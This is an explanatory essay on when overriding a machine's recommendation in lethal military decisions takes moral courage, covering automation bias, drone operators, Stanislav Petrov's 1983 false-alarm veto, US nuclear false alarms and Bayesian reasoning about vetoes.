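# Moral courage to override machine recommendations in lethal decisions

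## What does it mean to override a machine in a lethal decision, and when does it take moral courage?

Armed forces depend on machines to detect and identify possible targets. Satellites and radars warn of missiles, computers on ships and in missile batteries sort aircraft into friend and foe, and in the past few years AI programs have begun to propose people and buildings as targets. In most cases, a person still makes the decision to kill or can stop the attack. A *decision-support system* is software that gives a person information or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them. An *override* is a person's decision not to follow what a machine reports or recommends.

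An officer overrides a machine by firing on an aircraft that the computer has marked as friendly, or by holding fire on one it has marked as hostile. An override that stops or delays lethal force is a *veto*. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 reported a missile warning as false, made the most famous veto. People often hold it up as a model of *moral courage*, which means acting on a moral judgement despite expecting personal harm such as blame, ridicule or a damaged career. Many vetoes carry no such risk. A technician who notices a broken sensor and switches it off may prevent a massacre without needing any courage. Telling such cases apart requires knowing where in the process the person stood and what refusing would have involved.

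### Three places to say no

In early warning, the machine's output is an alarm that goes first to a duty officer, then to a command centre, and then perhaps to a head of government with minutes to decide on retaliation. People below the top of this chain don't kill anyone themselves. They pass the report on with a judgement attached, and they can veto it by calling the alarm false, passing it up as unconfirmed, or holding it long enough to check a second sensor. (A *false alarm* is a machine's report of a threat or target that is not there.) The veto is only partial, because people higher up may act anyway, and the officer may never find out what they would have done with a different report.

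Targeting software puts the person much closer to the weapon. In Project Maven, the US Defense Department's programme for building AI into its operations, a single click could send a target's coordinates to a weapon, according to Katrina Manson's 2026 book as discussed by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website on the psychology of moral decisions. The person can override the software by rejecting the target or sending it back for another look. The strike needs approval, so doing nothing withholds it, but this can be hard where everyone expects approval, because the person who does not click has to explain why. Ethics Unwrapped also quotes an Israeli intelligence officer who described spending 20 seconds on each target, doing dozens a day, and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

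A machine can influence a lethal decision without recommending anything. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes software that tracks objects on a screen and labels them as, for example, buildings, vehicles or people. Overriding a label means acting on the belief that it is wrong. It is unclear how much these labels influence people. In the researchers' simple shoot-or-don't-shoot scenarios, the labels made no significant difference.

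Defence against incoming missiles often leaves no time for approval, so operators can set some systems, such as the American Patriot in its automatic mode, to fire at whatever the computer classes as a threat. The engagement proceeds unless someone stops it, so a veto requires an action, such as pressing a hold control, returning the system to manual mode or ordering the battery to cease fire. An officer who hesitates therefore lets the engagement go ahead, whereas hesitating over a target that a system has only proposed temporarily spares whoever is there.

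### Trusting the machine too much, and too little

Much of the worry about human control concerns *automation bias*, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. The bias lies in relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. In *War and Technology*, the military ethicist Shannon French defines it more broadly, as the tendency to accept a computerised system's authority as superior to one's own or another human's. That definition would count a lookout as biased for trusting the radar over the naked eye on a foggy night, even though doing so is sensible.

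Automation bias produces two sorts of error, and the standard definitions come from the psychologist Linda Skitka's work for NASA. In *Automation*, Skitka defines an error of *commission* as following an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or in spite of that information. An error of *omission* is failing to notice a problem because the machine failed to detect it. An officer who approves a strike on a wrongly identified target when contrary evidence is available makes an error of commission. If the software shows no marker on the clinic next door and the officer therefore doesn't look, that is an error of omission. Errors of omission are harder to veto because nothing on the screen prompts the officer to check. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that imperfect decision aids lead people to make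 both errors, and that experts as well as beginners become complacent about automation.

In one of Skitka's experiments, students flew a simulated aircraft with gauges they knew were always accurate and an automated aid they knew was fallible. When the two conflicted, the students mostly followed the aid, even though they underrated it. They guessed that its directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. People can think poorly of a machine and still do what it recommends, so an officer's professed scepticism about AI is weak evidence of how that officer will act at the console.

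*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgement. French mentions a study in which senior medical professionals were much more likely to trust themselves over an AI system's advice, while less experienced doctors second-guessed themselves and deferred. We can't call either habit a bias without knowing whether the doctors or the system were right more often. But a colonel who dismisses a machine's warning because of seniority shows no more courage than a lieutenant who follows it.

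There is also the *moral buffer*, the reduced sense of responsibility people have when they act through a machine or on its recommendation. Manson, quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, observes that people tend to feel less responsible for mistakes when AI is involved. The buffer only helps officers who follow the machine, because they can blame it for a mistake, while an officer who wrongly overrules it has nothing else to blame. An officer who overrules the machine also risks being shamed or demoted by other people, including the commander who trusts the system, the colleagues who are waiting, and the board of inquiry that will later read the log.

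### What moral courage is

Rushworth Kidder's 2005 book *Moral Courage* breaks moral courage into three elements, which Wechsler (2007) sets out for public officials in *Rushworth Kidder's Book Moral Courage*. The person is committed to a moral principle, knows that supporting it is dangerous, and willingly endures the danger. Without the danger, the act is still decent but does not require courage. The danger can range from unpopularity to dismissal, lawsuits or physical harm. Inside organisations, the most common danger is looking disloyal or alienating one's superiors.

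Personal sacrifice alone does not make an override morally courageous either. Wechsler notes that a person can sacrifice a great deal for an immoral stand, which is brave but hardly moral, and cites Kidder, who lists wilfulness, conceit and moralising as counterfeits of moral courage. An officer who overrides a targeting program mainly to show that no computer gives him orders is displaying one of these counterfeits.

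In *Virtue ethics in the military*, Peter Olsthoorn notes that the terms "physical courage" and "moral courage" are not parallel. "Physical" refers to what is at stake, life and limb, while "moral" refers to the end that the person acts for. The main difference between the two is what the person risks, which in moral courage is esteem, popularity and the like. Olsthoorn adopts William Ian Miller's account, in which moral courage is the capacity to overcome the fear of shame and humiliation in order to, for example, admit mistakes or defy immoral or imprudent orders.

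Many physically brave soldiers, however, are more afraid of looking like cowards than of dying, according to Olsthoorn, and armed forces build tight groups to make use of this fear. Soldiers who are brave for this reason have spent years giving in to the fear of shame that they would have to overcome to show moral courage. Olsthoorn concludes that more cohesive units seem more prone to a lack of moral courage, though he concedes that most research on cohesion as a source of bravery is dated and some of it is unsound. Physical courage benefits comrades, but moral courage more often benefits outsiders, and few people are further outside a unit than those under a proposed strike.

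In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes a kind of bravery that rests on shame, which he calls political courage. Citizens face danger to avoid penalties and reproach, as Homer's Hector does when he imagines what Polydamas will say of him. Aristotle considers this the nearest thing to true courage, but not quite the same (*Other things often called "courage"*). He defines true courage as a mean between cowardice and overconfidence, also translated as rashness (*The motive of courage and the vices opposed to courage*). A brave person fears the right things, for the right reason, in the right way and at the right time, and acts for a noble end.

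It is easy to forget the rash end of that scale when the subject is refusing to kill. An officer who dismisses a missile alarm without looking at it, when the missiles may be real, is no braver than one who looks. Olsthoorn objects that Aristotle seems to have meant only physical courage on the battlefield, and that this is too narrow for today's soldiers. The objection is fair, but the idea of a mean also applies well to someone who fears for their career.

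### What it is easily confused with

Competence is the quality most likely to be mistaken for courage. Aristotle observes that professional soldiers seem brave because they know which dangers are empty, and that they are the first to run when the danger turns out to be real. An engineer who dismisses a radar alarm because that radar is known to mistake flocks of birds for aircraft shows expertise, but the decision takes courage only if the engineer will suffer for it in some way. Ignorance can also look like courage. A lieutenant who refuses without knowing that refusal could end a career is not being courageous.

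Overriding a machine is also different from disobeying an order. An officer whose job is to approve targets has the authority to reject them, so a veto may be obedient and still take courage if a roomful of people is waiting for a yes. And soldiers disobey for many reasons, including fear. Conscientious objectors refuse military service, or a particular war, usually before there is a specific target. The person who vetoes a strike stays in the job and accepts that some killings are justified, but refuses this one.

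### Courage at a safe distance

Many of the people who approve a machine's targets sit at desks far from any fighting. A proposed US medal for drone operators set off a public dispute about whether such people can be brave. Leon Panetta, then US Defence Secretary, planned the Distinguished Warfare Medal, which would have outranked the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2013. Sparrow (2015) argues in *Martial and moral courage in tele-operated warfare* that the dispute exposed a deep ambivalence about whether people who kill by remote control are really at war.

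Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argued in 2013 that drone operators have little need for courage. As Rebera and Wood (2025) summarise his argument in *Virtues and Rules in War*, courage means overcoming fear, and a pilot thousands of kilometres from danger has nothing to fear. Jesse Kirkpatrick replied in the *Journal of Military Ethics* in 2015 that such critics had defined "risk" too narrowly, as the risk of bodily injury, and had overlooked risks that drone operators do run. Operators may suffer psychological harm, and they may have to risk their reputation, income, career and relationships to do what is right.

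Sparrow concedes that drone operators arguably show courage by turning up for work knowing the risk of trauma. Studies of US Air Force drone crews had found symptoms of post-traumatic stress at rates comparable to those among pilots of manned aircraft. On moral courage, he separates obeying an order to kill from disobeying one. Kirkpatrick had taken operators' trauma as evidence that killing requires moral courage of them. Sparrow doubts this because a person can be traumatised by something that caused no qualms at the time, and the memory of having had no qualms may be part of the trauma. He accepts, based on operators' own accounts, that at least some of them kill reluctantly.

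Sparrow much more readily credits drone operators with courage when they refuse an order to kill. He lists reasons why refusal might be easier for them than for a marine in a firefight. Commanders know that the system records everything and will be careful what they order, operators are less likely to be terrified or enraged, and the demands of loyalty are weaker at a distance. But disobeying an order to kill is still likely to have worse immediate consequences for the operator than obeying it, so Sparrow calls refusal "the epitome of moral courage" among drone crews.

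Sparrow will not call this courage *martial*. Military lawyers, accountants and supply officers also receive improper orders, probably more often than drone crews do, and nobody calls their refusals martial. A drone operator's refusal does concern killing, but if refusing to kill is martial courage, then deserters and conscientious objectors have the most of it, which Sparrow thinks stretches the word too far. Kirkpatrick answered again in *Reply to Sparrow: Martial Courage – or Merely Courage?* (2015). Rebera and Wood have since defended the martial virtues for remote fighters, citing the conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine, though those pilots work close to the front and live with a near-constant risk of death, which makes them an awkward example of fighting from safety.

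Kirkpatrick and Sparrow agree that someone in complete physical safety can show moral courage by refusing to kill. For an officer who must approve or stop an attack on a target recommended by a machine, that point is important, and which adjective we put before "courage" matters little.

### A test

Together, these accounts yield four conditions for a veto to be an act of moral courage: the person doubts that the killing is justified, has a real choice, expects to suffer for refusing, and refuses anyway. Doubt, expected suffering and refusal are Kidder's principle, danger and endurance applied to a single decision. Real choice is added because someone working with a machine may have only two seconds to act, or no control to press, and so may not have decided anything.

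The doubt will usually be factual, such as whether an object is a missile or whether a man on a roof is a fighter. It becomes a moral doubt when the person treats it as a reason the killing may be wrong. An officer who holds fire to save ammunition does not do this. Moral courage does not require being right. It serves a moral cause "at least in the eyes of the agent", in Olsthoorn's phrase, so an officer who honestly doubts, blocks a justified strike and loses a career over it has been brave, even though the decision was a mistake, possibly a terrible one.

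French retells the case of Colonel Michael Campbell of the US Marines, who had orders in Somalia in 1992 to destroy three tanks on the edge of a poor civilian community. As his unit came into range, the turrets turned towards it. His superiors on the radio and the subordinates around him were shouting for him to order the attack. He refused, with little more than a hesitation to go on. Then the hatches opened, and children who had been playing in the abandoned tanks climbed out. Campbell clearly had doubts, a choice and something to lose by refusing, although part of the risk was physical, since real crews would have fired on him and his men. His refusal would still count as courageous under the test if there had been real crews. French asks the reader to imagine how much more pressure he would have felt if an AI system had firmly identified the tanks as urgent targets.

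A second case shows excellent judgement, but it is hard to say whether it also took courage. The US Air Force officer Joseph Chapa describes it in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing* (2019). In 2015 a controller on the ground asked the crew of a Reaper, an armed drone, to strike a group of fighters. The crew thought that the men's tactics, clothing and weapons looked too organised for the local enemy. They checked "two or three times" with the controller, who could see the same video and insisted that these were not his men. The pilot refused to shoot. About eight to ten minutes later, when the fighting was over, the controller realised that they were his men. Chapa describes a pilot confident in his assessment, but reports nothing about what the pilot expected to suffer for refusing. What the person risked is easier to see in a case from Controversies in Military Ethics & Security Policy's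 *Military virtues for today* (2021). An acting sergeant overseeing a Reaper team held, against the opinion of everyone present, that a parcel on the back of a Taliban target's motorbike was a child, and the sergeant was right.

All of these people were resisting other people, and none of them overrode a machine. This difference matters because the Reaper crew could go back to the controller and ask again, whereas rerunning a classifier on the same image will normally return the same label.

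### The person who has no doubt

The doubt condition fails easily with machines, because an officer whom the machine has persuaded has no doubt to act on and so nothing to be brave about. Skitka distinguishes two ways people make errors of commission. They may never look for other information, or they may see it and discount it in favour of the machine's. Neither is cowardice in Aristotle's sense, because the coward is too afraid and these people see nothing to fear.

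People who trust a machine too much are not necessarily lazy or unintelligent. French describes an experiment in which computer scientists deliberately built a bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course then judged its predictions. In French's view, far too many of them trusted it until they learned how it worked.

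A doubt may not last, because people who have accepted an identification tend to read new information as support for it, which is called confirmation bias. Ethics Unwrapped cites an American drone strike that killed ten civilians. The Air Force Inspector General blamed confirmation bias for distorting what the operators thought they saw, though the case seems not to have involved AI. A military AI adviser warned Manson that a chatbot can produce several false reasons why a strike is valid and legal, depending on how someone phrases the question. An officer who has a slight doubt and asks a chatbot for reassurance may well get it.

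An officer who doubts bad advice but follows it to avoid trouble may be a coward. Another officer may follow the same advice out of inattention, misplaced trust, or reasonable reliance on a good tool that was wrong this time, and these cases look alike from the outside. An officer who was persuaded by the machine still bears some blame. French and Lisa Lindsay hold that people who use AI in military roles have a duty to make sure it is working correctly, just as infantry check their weapons. It may take courage to ask for another ten minutes, or to see the image behind the label, while a room full of people waits, even before the officer has any real doubt.

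## What did Stanislav Petrov do in 1983, and was it moral courage?

Stanislav Petrov, a software engineer and lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air-defence forces, had helped to build the warning system he overrode in September 1983. He was then deputy head of the department responsible for the algorithms of Oko ("eye"), a new network of satellites that watched American missile fields for launches. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his time improving Oko's software and also took regular 12-hour shifts in command of its control centre near Moscow.

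Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which left leaders perhaps 15 minutes to decide how to respond. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain that the satellites were meant to extend this to about 30 minutes. The Soviet Union put them into service in late 1982, before the system was fully ready. On 1 September 1983, Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that members of the Politburo, the military and the intelligence services feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike.

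### The night of 26 September

Most of what we know about the alarm comes from interviews Petrov gave a decade or more later, and the details vary more than the main sequence of events. At 64, he recalled in the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* that he was "drenched in sweat", but at 65 he told an interviewer, in a 2004 Sun Journal article, "I was not sweating".

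Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The system reported one American missile and rated the report's reliability "highest". Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that he sat frozen for a few seconds. A minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the warning changed from "launch" to "missile strike". A target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of computer checks, and the reported missiles had passed them all. His staff jumped up from their desks and looked at him, and he shouted at them over an intercom to sit down and get on with their work.

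Petrov had two other sources of information. A group of operators who also watched the American missile fields told him they had registered no missiles, but they were only a support service, and by his account the protocol required him to base the decision on the computer's readouts. The ground radar also showed nothing. Petrov trusted it more than the satellites, according to an Associated Press interview in the Macau Daily Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), but it could detect missiles only well after their launch. Real missiles would not have appeared on it in the first minutes, so the lack of a signal then was very weak evidence of a false alarm.

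He then rang the duty officer at headquarters and reported a malfunction. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) quotes one of his accounts, in which he made the call after two minutes. Many retellings omit the call and have Petrov keeping the alarm to himself. Even the BBC's article opens with the claim that he decided not to report the missiles to his superiors, then describes his call to them. Petrov gave his superiors his judgement and left them free to reject it, rather than concealing the alarm from them.

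The main warning centre probably already knew about the alarm when Petrov reported it as false. Nikolai Sobinov, who commanded Petrov's unit, recalls in *Zona otvetstvennosti* (Pozdeev, 2019), a Russian volume of memoirs and tributes, that the unit's command post had reported the launches to the centre before Petrov told it the information was false. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, says in the same book that Petrov stopped the false information from reaching the centre, that the alarm showed a mass launch, and that it happened in July. Sobinov is the better witness on these points because he arrived at the command post soon after Petrov's report, and his date and his description of single missiles match the other accounts.

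After the call, Petrov could only wait to see whether the missiles would land. He told the BBC that 23 minutes passed before he realised that nothing had happened.

Investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight, and Forden and colleagues reconstruct how this could have happened. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 km up and viewed the missile fields in Montana at a grazing angle, through a great deal of air. Its designers had chosen this angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But high clouds lie above much of that air, and near the autumn equinox the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight at the satellite. The system counted another launch each time another cloud did this.

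If this explanation is right, the five reports repeated a single error and should not be counted as five separate pieces of evidence. The 28 or 29 checks may also have been weaker evidence than they seemed, because if they all examined the same flash of light, passing all of them proved little more than passing the first.

### How close it came to war

Petrov could not launch anything. His job was to assess alarms and report them up the chain of command. In *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describes the levels above Petrov as the higher command centres, including the air-defence forces, then the General Staff, and finally the national leadership. Podvig says "nobody would've pressed the button." The leadership would first have issued a preliminary command, which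 only made it possible to transmit a launch order, and would have given the order itself only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general and an expert on the same forces, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for the radars to confirm an attack anyway. PIR Center quotes another retired general, Vasily Lata, who says the satellites were still in trial operation and nobody had yet connected them to the nuclear forces' control system.

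Bruce Blair, then director of the Center for Defense Information in Washington, disagreed. He told the South China Morning Post that "this is the closest we've come to accidental nuclear war". Podvig once sounded more alarmed, too. In a 2000 article, he, Forden and Postol called the incident "all but disastrous" and described the arrangements for launch authority at the time as unclear.

Podvig's later account is more convincing than Blair's remark because it lists the steps that would all have had to go wrong. But frightened leaders might not have followed that procedure. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, the world would probably have survived, but at a somewhat higher risk, because the General Staff might have raised the readiness of its forces and the Americans might have noticed.

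Whether Petrov was brave depends on what he thought would happen. He seems to have believed his word was decisive. "I knew perfectly well that nobody would be able to correct my mistake," he told the BBC.

### His reasons

The reason Petrov gave most often was the number of missiles. He had been trained to expect an American first strike to involve hundreds of them, launched together to destroy the Soviet ability to retaliate. He told the Washington Post in 1999, "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles" (quoted in Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*).

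He also distrusted the new system, and the alarm made him more suspicious because he was not sure a real target could have passed so many checks so cleanly under the conditions that night. The objection was unusual, since most people find a warning more convincing when the system assigns it a higher confidence level, and it probably took someone who knew the software to think of it.

Petrov also credited his background. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. He believed that any of them would have raised the alarm. Nobody can check this, and his colleagues might have disputed it.

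None of these reasons made him certain. In 2004 he described himself as "not even close to 100 percent" sure, and in 2015 he put the odds at 50-50. He also told the South China Morning Post that if he had used only his brain he would have had to report a real strike, but that intuition told him otherwise. This is odd, because he immediately went on to give a good argument based on the number of missiles.

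Petrov's accounts of his motives are hard to reconcile. In 2015 he told Simon Shuster of TIME that he "didn't want to be the one responsible for starting a third world war" (Shuster, 2017, *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*). That same year he told the Associated Press almost the opposite, that he had no time to think about whether he would start World War III because he had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. When Shuster brought up heroism, Petrov answered, "Nonsense! I was just doing my job."

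### What happened to him afterwards

The army officially reprimanded Petrov for failing to fill in his logbook during the alarm, which he had spent with a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. Accounts conflict about the rest of his treatment.

- **Praise or blame.** Petrov recalled that Votintsev praised him at first, and that investigators then questioned him hard about the missing notes. The Associated Press reports that his commanding officer did not support him at the time. Sobinov remembers Votintsev listening to the report that night without a word of reproach, and saying later that Petrov had acted competently.
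- **His career.** The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* states that he lost promotions, moved to another post and retired early because he had embarrassed his superiors. The 2004 interview agrees that he got no further promotion. But in it Petrov denied that anyone had persecuted him, and said that he went on commanding shifts in the bunker. He left the military in 1984 for technical work on satellites, and retired in 1993 to look after his sick wife.
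- **Dismissal.** PIR Center maintains that the army discharged him for talking about the incident without permission. This is hard to believe, because he had left years before Votintsev made the story public in the early 1990s.

According to Forden and colleagues, Petrov thought the investigators wanted a scapegoat. He also explained, plausibly, that nobody rewarded him because a medal would have meant admitting that the technology was faulty. On balance, the evidence suggests that he went through an unpleasant investigation and that his career stalled. It doesn't support the story that the Soviet state ruined him for saving the world.

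### Moral courage or good engineering?

Petrov easily meets two of the four conditions for moral courage. He refused, and he had a real choice, since he had a telephone and a few minutes, and no rule limited how long he could think before reporting. Whether he had moral doubts and expected to suffer for refusing is harder to establish.

People disagree about whether Petrov was allowed to make that choice. The BBC calls it a breach of his instructions, and PIR Center argues that analysing the alarm was the main centre's job, not his. However, Sobinov told Votintsev that night that Petrov had acted correctly under the instructions. Sobinov dismisses Petrov's fame in the West as political speculation, so his support for Petrov on this point is strong evidence. Petrov had also written the emergency protocol himself, according to the 2004 interview. He was most likely acting within his duties,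 but he may still have shown courage.

Petrov had plenty of doubt about whether the missiles existed. Whether he also had moral doubts depends on which of his 2015 interviews we believe. He told TIME that he did not want to start a war, but he told the Associated Press that he was testing a computer.

The evidence is weakest on whether he expected to suffer for his decision. He told the BBC that if he had passed the alarm up, "nobody would have said a word against it", so he knew that following the machine was safe. Refusing was dangerous whether or not the missiles were real. If they were real, five of them would have left much of the Soviet state intact, and its officials would have wanted to know who had reported a malfunction. If they were not, he would have exposed a fault in a system whose makers were very proud of it. But Petrov does not describe weighing these risks at the time. He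 describes fearing the missiles and panic among his staff. He was later reprimanded over a logbook, which he could hardly have foreseen.

All this fits the view that Petrov was a good engineer who made a sound judgement. He knew the software and knew it was new, and the attack it reported made no military sense.

The trouble with this reading is the 50-50. An engineer who is half sure of something should report being half sure, and Petrov could have passed the alarm up as unconfirmed. Instead he told his superiors in a firm voice that it was false. The gap between what he believed and what he reported needs explaining, and the best explanation is that he had decided which mistake he would rather make. That is a moral decision. It is also an uncomfortable one, because he kept his uncertainty from the people whose job was to weigh it. (He may have arrived at the figure only later, as a way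 of saying that he hadn't been sure. Whether even odds were reasonable, given only five missiles, is a question of probability.)

Podvig, who does more than anyone to play down the legend, still thinks it took "courage and guts" to contradict the computer in such a rigid hierarchy. Petrov probably passes the test of moral courage, but narrowly. The case for his courage rests more on the kind of organisation he worked in than on anything he remembered feeling.

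### The American false alarms

The United States had several false alarms in the years shortly before 1983, and they ended without anyone in Petrov's position. On 9 November 1979, test software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow got into the live warning display at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and so did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

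*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes a false alarm in which the display had all the signs of a full-scale attack. Petrov's best argument, that nobody starts a war with five missiles, would have been useless in that case, because an officer who relied on it would have had to conclude that a war had started. Radars and satellites exposed the error because they showed no attack.

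A 46-cent computer chip caused the false alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD's computer constantly sent out messages giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, to test the lines. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Podvig pieces together what followed in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), though the official records disagree in places.

At 2.25 a.m. a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. The officers there also had a direct feed from some of the sensors. According to a Senate report, they rang NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD gave the all-clear at 2.28, and the crews soon shut the engines down. The false numbers then spread to the Pentagon, where one display showed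 that 220 missiles had already landed.

By then all the command posts believed the data were wrong. Even so, at 2.49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference, the second-highest level of alert meeting, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. NORAD issued a formal "no" at 2.54, and the episode was over after 33 minutes. Three days later the same error recurred, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to start their engines again.

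One of these alarms may have led to a telephone call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. His military assistant woke him at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack, and Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he heard that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 account follows Robert Gates's memoirs and dates the call to November 1979, whereas Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

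Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured Carter afterwards that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible step. Those safeguards depended on independent sensors as well as people, and an officer who doubted the screen could call someone with better information. NORAD could send "no" as a standard message, so nobody had to risk a career on a hunch.

Podvig is less impressed than Brown. The operators could see from the satellites and radars that no attack was under way, but they still gave weight to a screen of random numbers because their checklists told them what to do next. The checklists had no step for questioning the machine, and the operators did not feel free to add one. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argues that the same errors could have had much worse consequences during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

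The Soviet system also had radars and several layers of officers above Petrov, so the difference between the two countries was smaller than in the legend. Still, a system that gives an officer someone to call is better than one that depends on the officer having Petrov's nerve.

### Why famous refusals are a poor guide

We know about Petrov because he was right, and because Votintsev talked about the incident after the Soviet Union fell. Many other people have looked at a missile warning and correctly concluded that there was no attack. In 1979 and 1980, American commands held between 1,500 and 2,000 low-level missile conferences a year, the lowest level there was, and fewer than 100 of them concerned something that might have threatened North America.

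The Soviet Union had many other false alarms. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an unsourced list, includes one from January 1978, when staff at a warning station in Irkutsk set off an attack alert with a simulator while preparing for a visit by a senior party official. According to the list, the 1983 alarm did not get as far as some of the lesser-known ones, because no false warning went out beyond the early-warning system.

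We can't learn from these cases how often it is wise to refuse. No early-warning system has yet had a real nuclear attack to detect, so everyone who has called such an alarm false has been right. An officer who dismissed every alarm without checking it would have the same perfect record as Petrov. We therefore can't use the record to distinguish good judgement from negligence, and the difference would matter only in a real attack, which would be catastrophic.

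Suppose a second officer had Petrov's training, saw the same five missiles on the screen and judged the odds to be even, but the missiles were real. That officer would be just as brave for calling the alarm false, but would win no prizes for it. If Petrov's 50-50 odds were right, half of all officers who made his decision in his position would be wrong. In ordinary air defence, where attacks do happen, a mistaken refusal can kill the people the battery was protecting, and it is more likely to lead to an inquiry than to public praise.

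To learn how often refusing is right, we would need to count every refusal, including the mistaken ones and those so routine that nobody noticed them. Before June 1980, NORAD did not record the two or three times a year when its own equipment sent out false information, so nobody can say how many officers saw a warning, disbelieved it and went back to work.

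## When is overriding the machine the right decision?

Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. To judge whether that estimate was reasonable, we need to know how often such alarms are false. Whether he should have refused at those odds also depends on how the harm from acting on a false alarm compares with the harm from dismissing a real attack. The worked examples below use simple arithmetic to help with both questions, but their figures are illustrative, not measured.

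### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that in any given hour there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that a nuclear attack is under way. Statisticians call this estimate, made before anyone looks at the screen, the *prior*. The warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives one false alarm per 10,000 hours, or about one every 14 months. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is about 9%, though many people would guess that an attack is probable.

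A billion hours would include 10,000 with an attack. The system would detect 9,900 of those and give about 100,000 false alarms in the other hours. Although the system rarely makes a mistake, attacks are even rarer, so only about 9% of alarms (9,900 of roughly 109,900) would be real.

Bayes' theorem, the rule behind this sum, can also account for further evidence. Petrov's screen showed five missiles when he had learned to expect hundreds. Suppose a report of five missiles is 50 times more likely in a false alarm than in a real attack. The odds of an attack, which were about 1 to 10, then fall to about 1 to 500, a chance of roughly 0.2%.

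The same calculation gives Petrov's 50-50 only if the prior probability of an attack was about 1 in 200 per hour, which would make an attack within the week more likely than not. Soviet leaders were nervous in September 1983, but there is little sign that they were that nervous. Petrov could also have reached even odds from a prior of about 1 in 10,000 if he ignored the number of missiles. But by his own argument about that number, he should have been much surer that the alarm was false, and the evidence supported his firm report to headquarters better than his private doubts.

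The weak point in this reasoning is the prior probability of an attack, because there is no record of nuclear attacks to count. Air defenders have more data. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon task force on the first 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have been expected to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties. Suppose the batteries had detected every missile and misidentified only one sortie in a thousand as a missile. Then 41 of their 50 alarms would have been false. (This is too simple, because not every aircraft flew within range of a battery.) A crew that knows its equipment is "99.9% accurate" may not realise that most of its alarms are false.

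### How sure does an officer have to be?

Let q be the chance that the machine is wrong. Count the harm of missing a lawful target as 1, and suppose that a wrongful killing is k times as bad. If the officer approves the strike, the expected harm is q × k. If the officer vetoes it, the expected harm is 1 − q, the chance that the target was lawful after all. The veto does less harm when q × k is greater than 1 − q, which simplifies to:

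q > 1/(1 + k)

If a wrongful killing is nine times as bad as a missed target, an officer should hold fire when the chance that the target is not a fighter exceeds 10%. An officer who is 85% sure that the machine has found a fighter should therefore hold fire, even though the machine is probably right. The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 1% if a wrongful killing is 99 times as bad.

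If the alarm was equally likely to be real or false, Petrov was right to call it false as long as helping to start a nuclear war by mistake was worse than failing to report a real attack. It surely was, because the Soviet Union could still have retaliated after five warheads had landed, while nobody can recall a launched missile. But the formula fits Petrov's case less well than it would fit a final decision, because his was not final.

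The threshold also changes if the officer can ask for a second look. Suppose a second look always exposes a mistake, and the delay does a tenth as much harm as losing the target. With k at 9, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above about 1%. The officer may therefore have good reason to ask even when the chance of error is far too low to justify refusing. In missile defence, officers often don't have this option, because a delay of a few seconds can be as bad as not firing.

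### Who decides how bad each mistake is?

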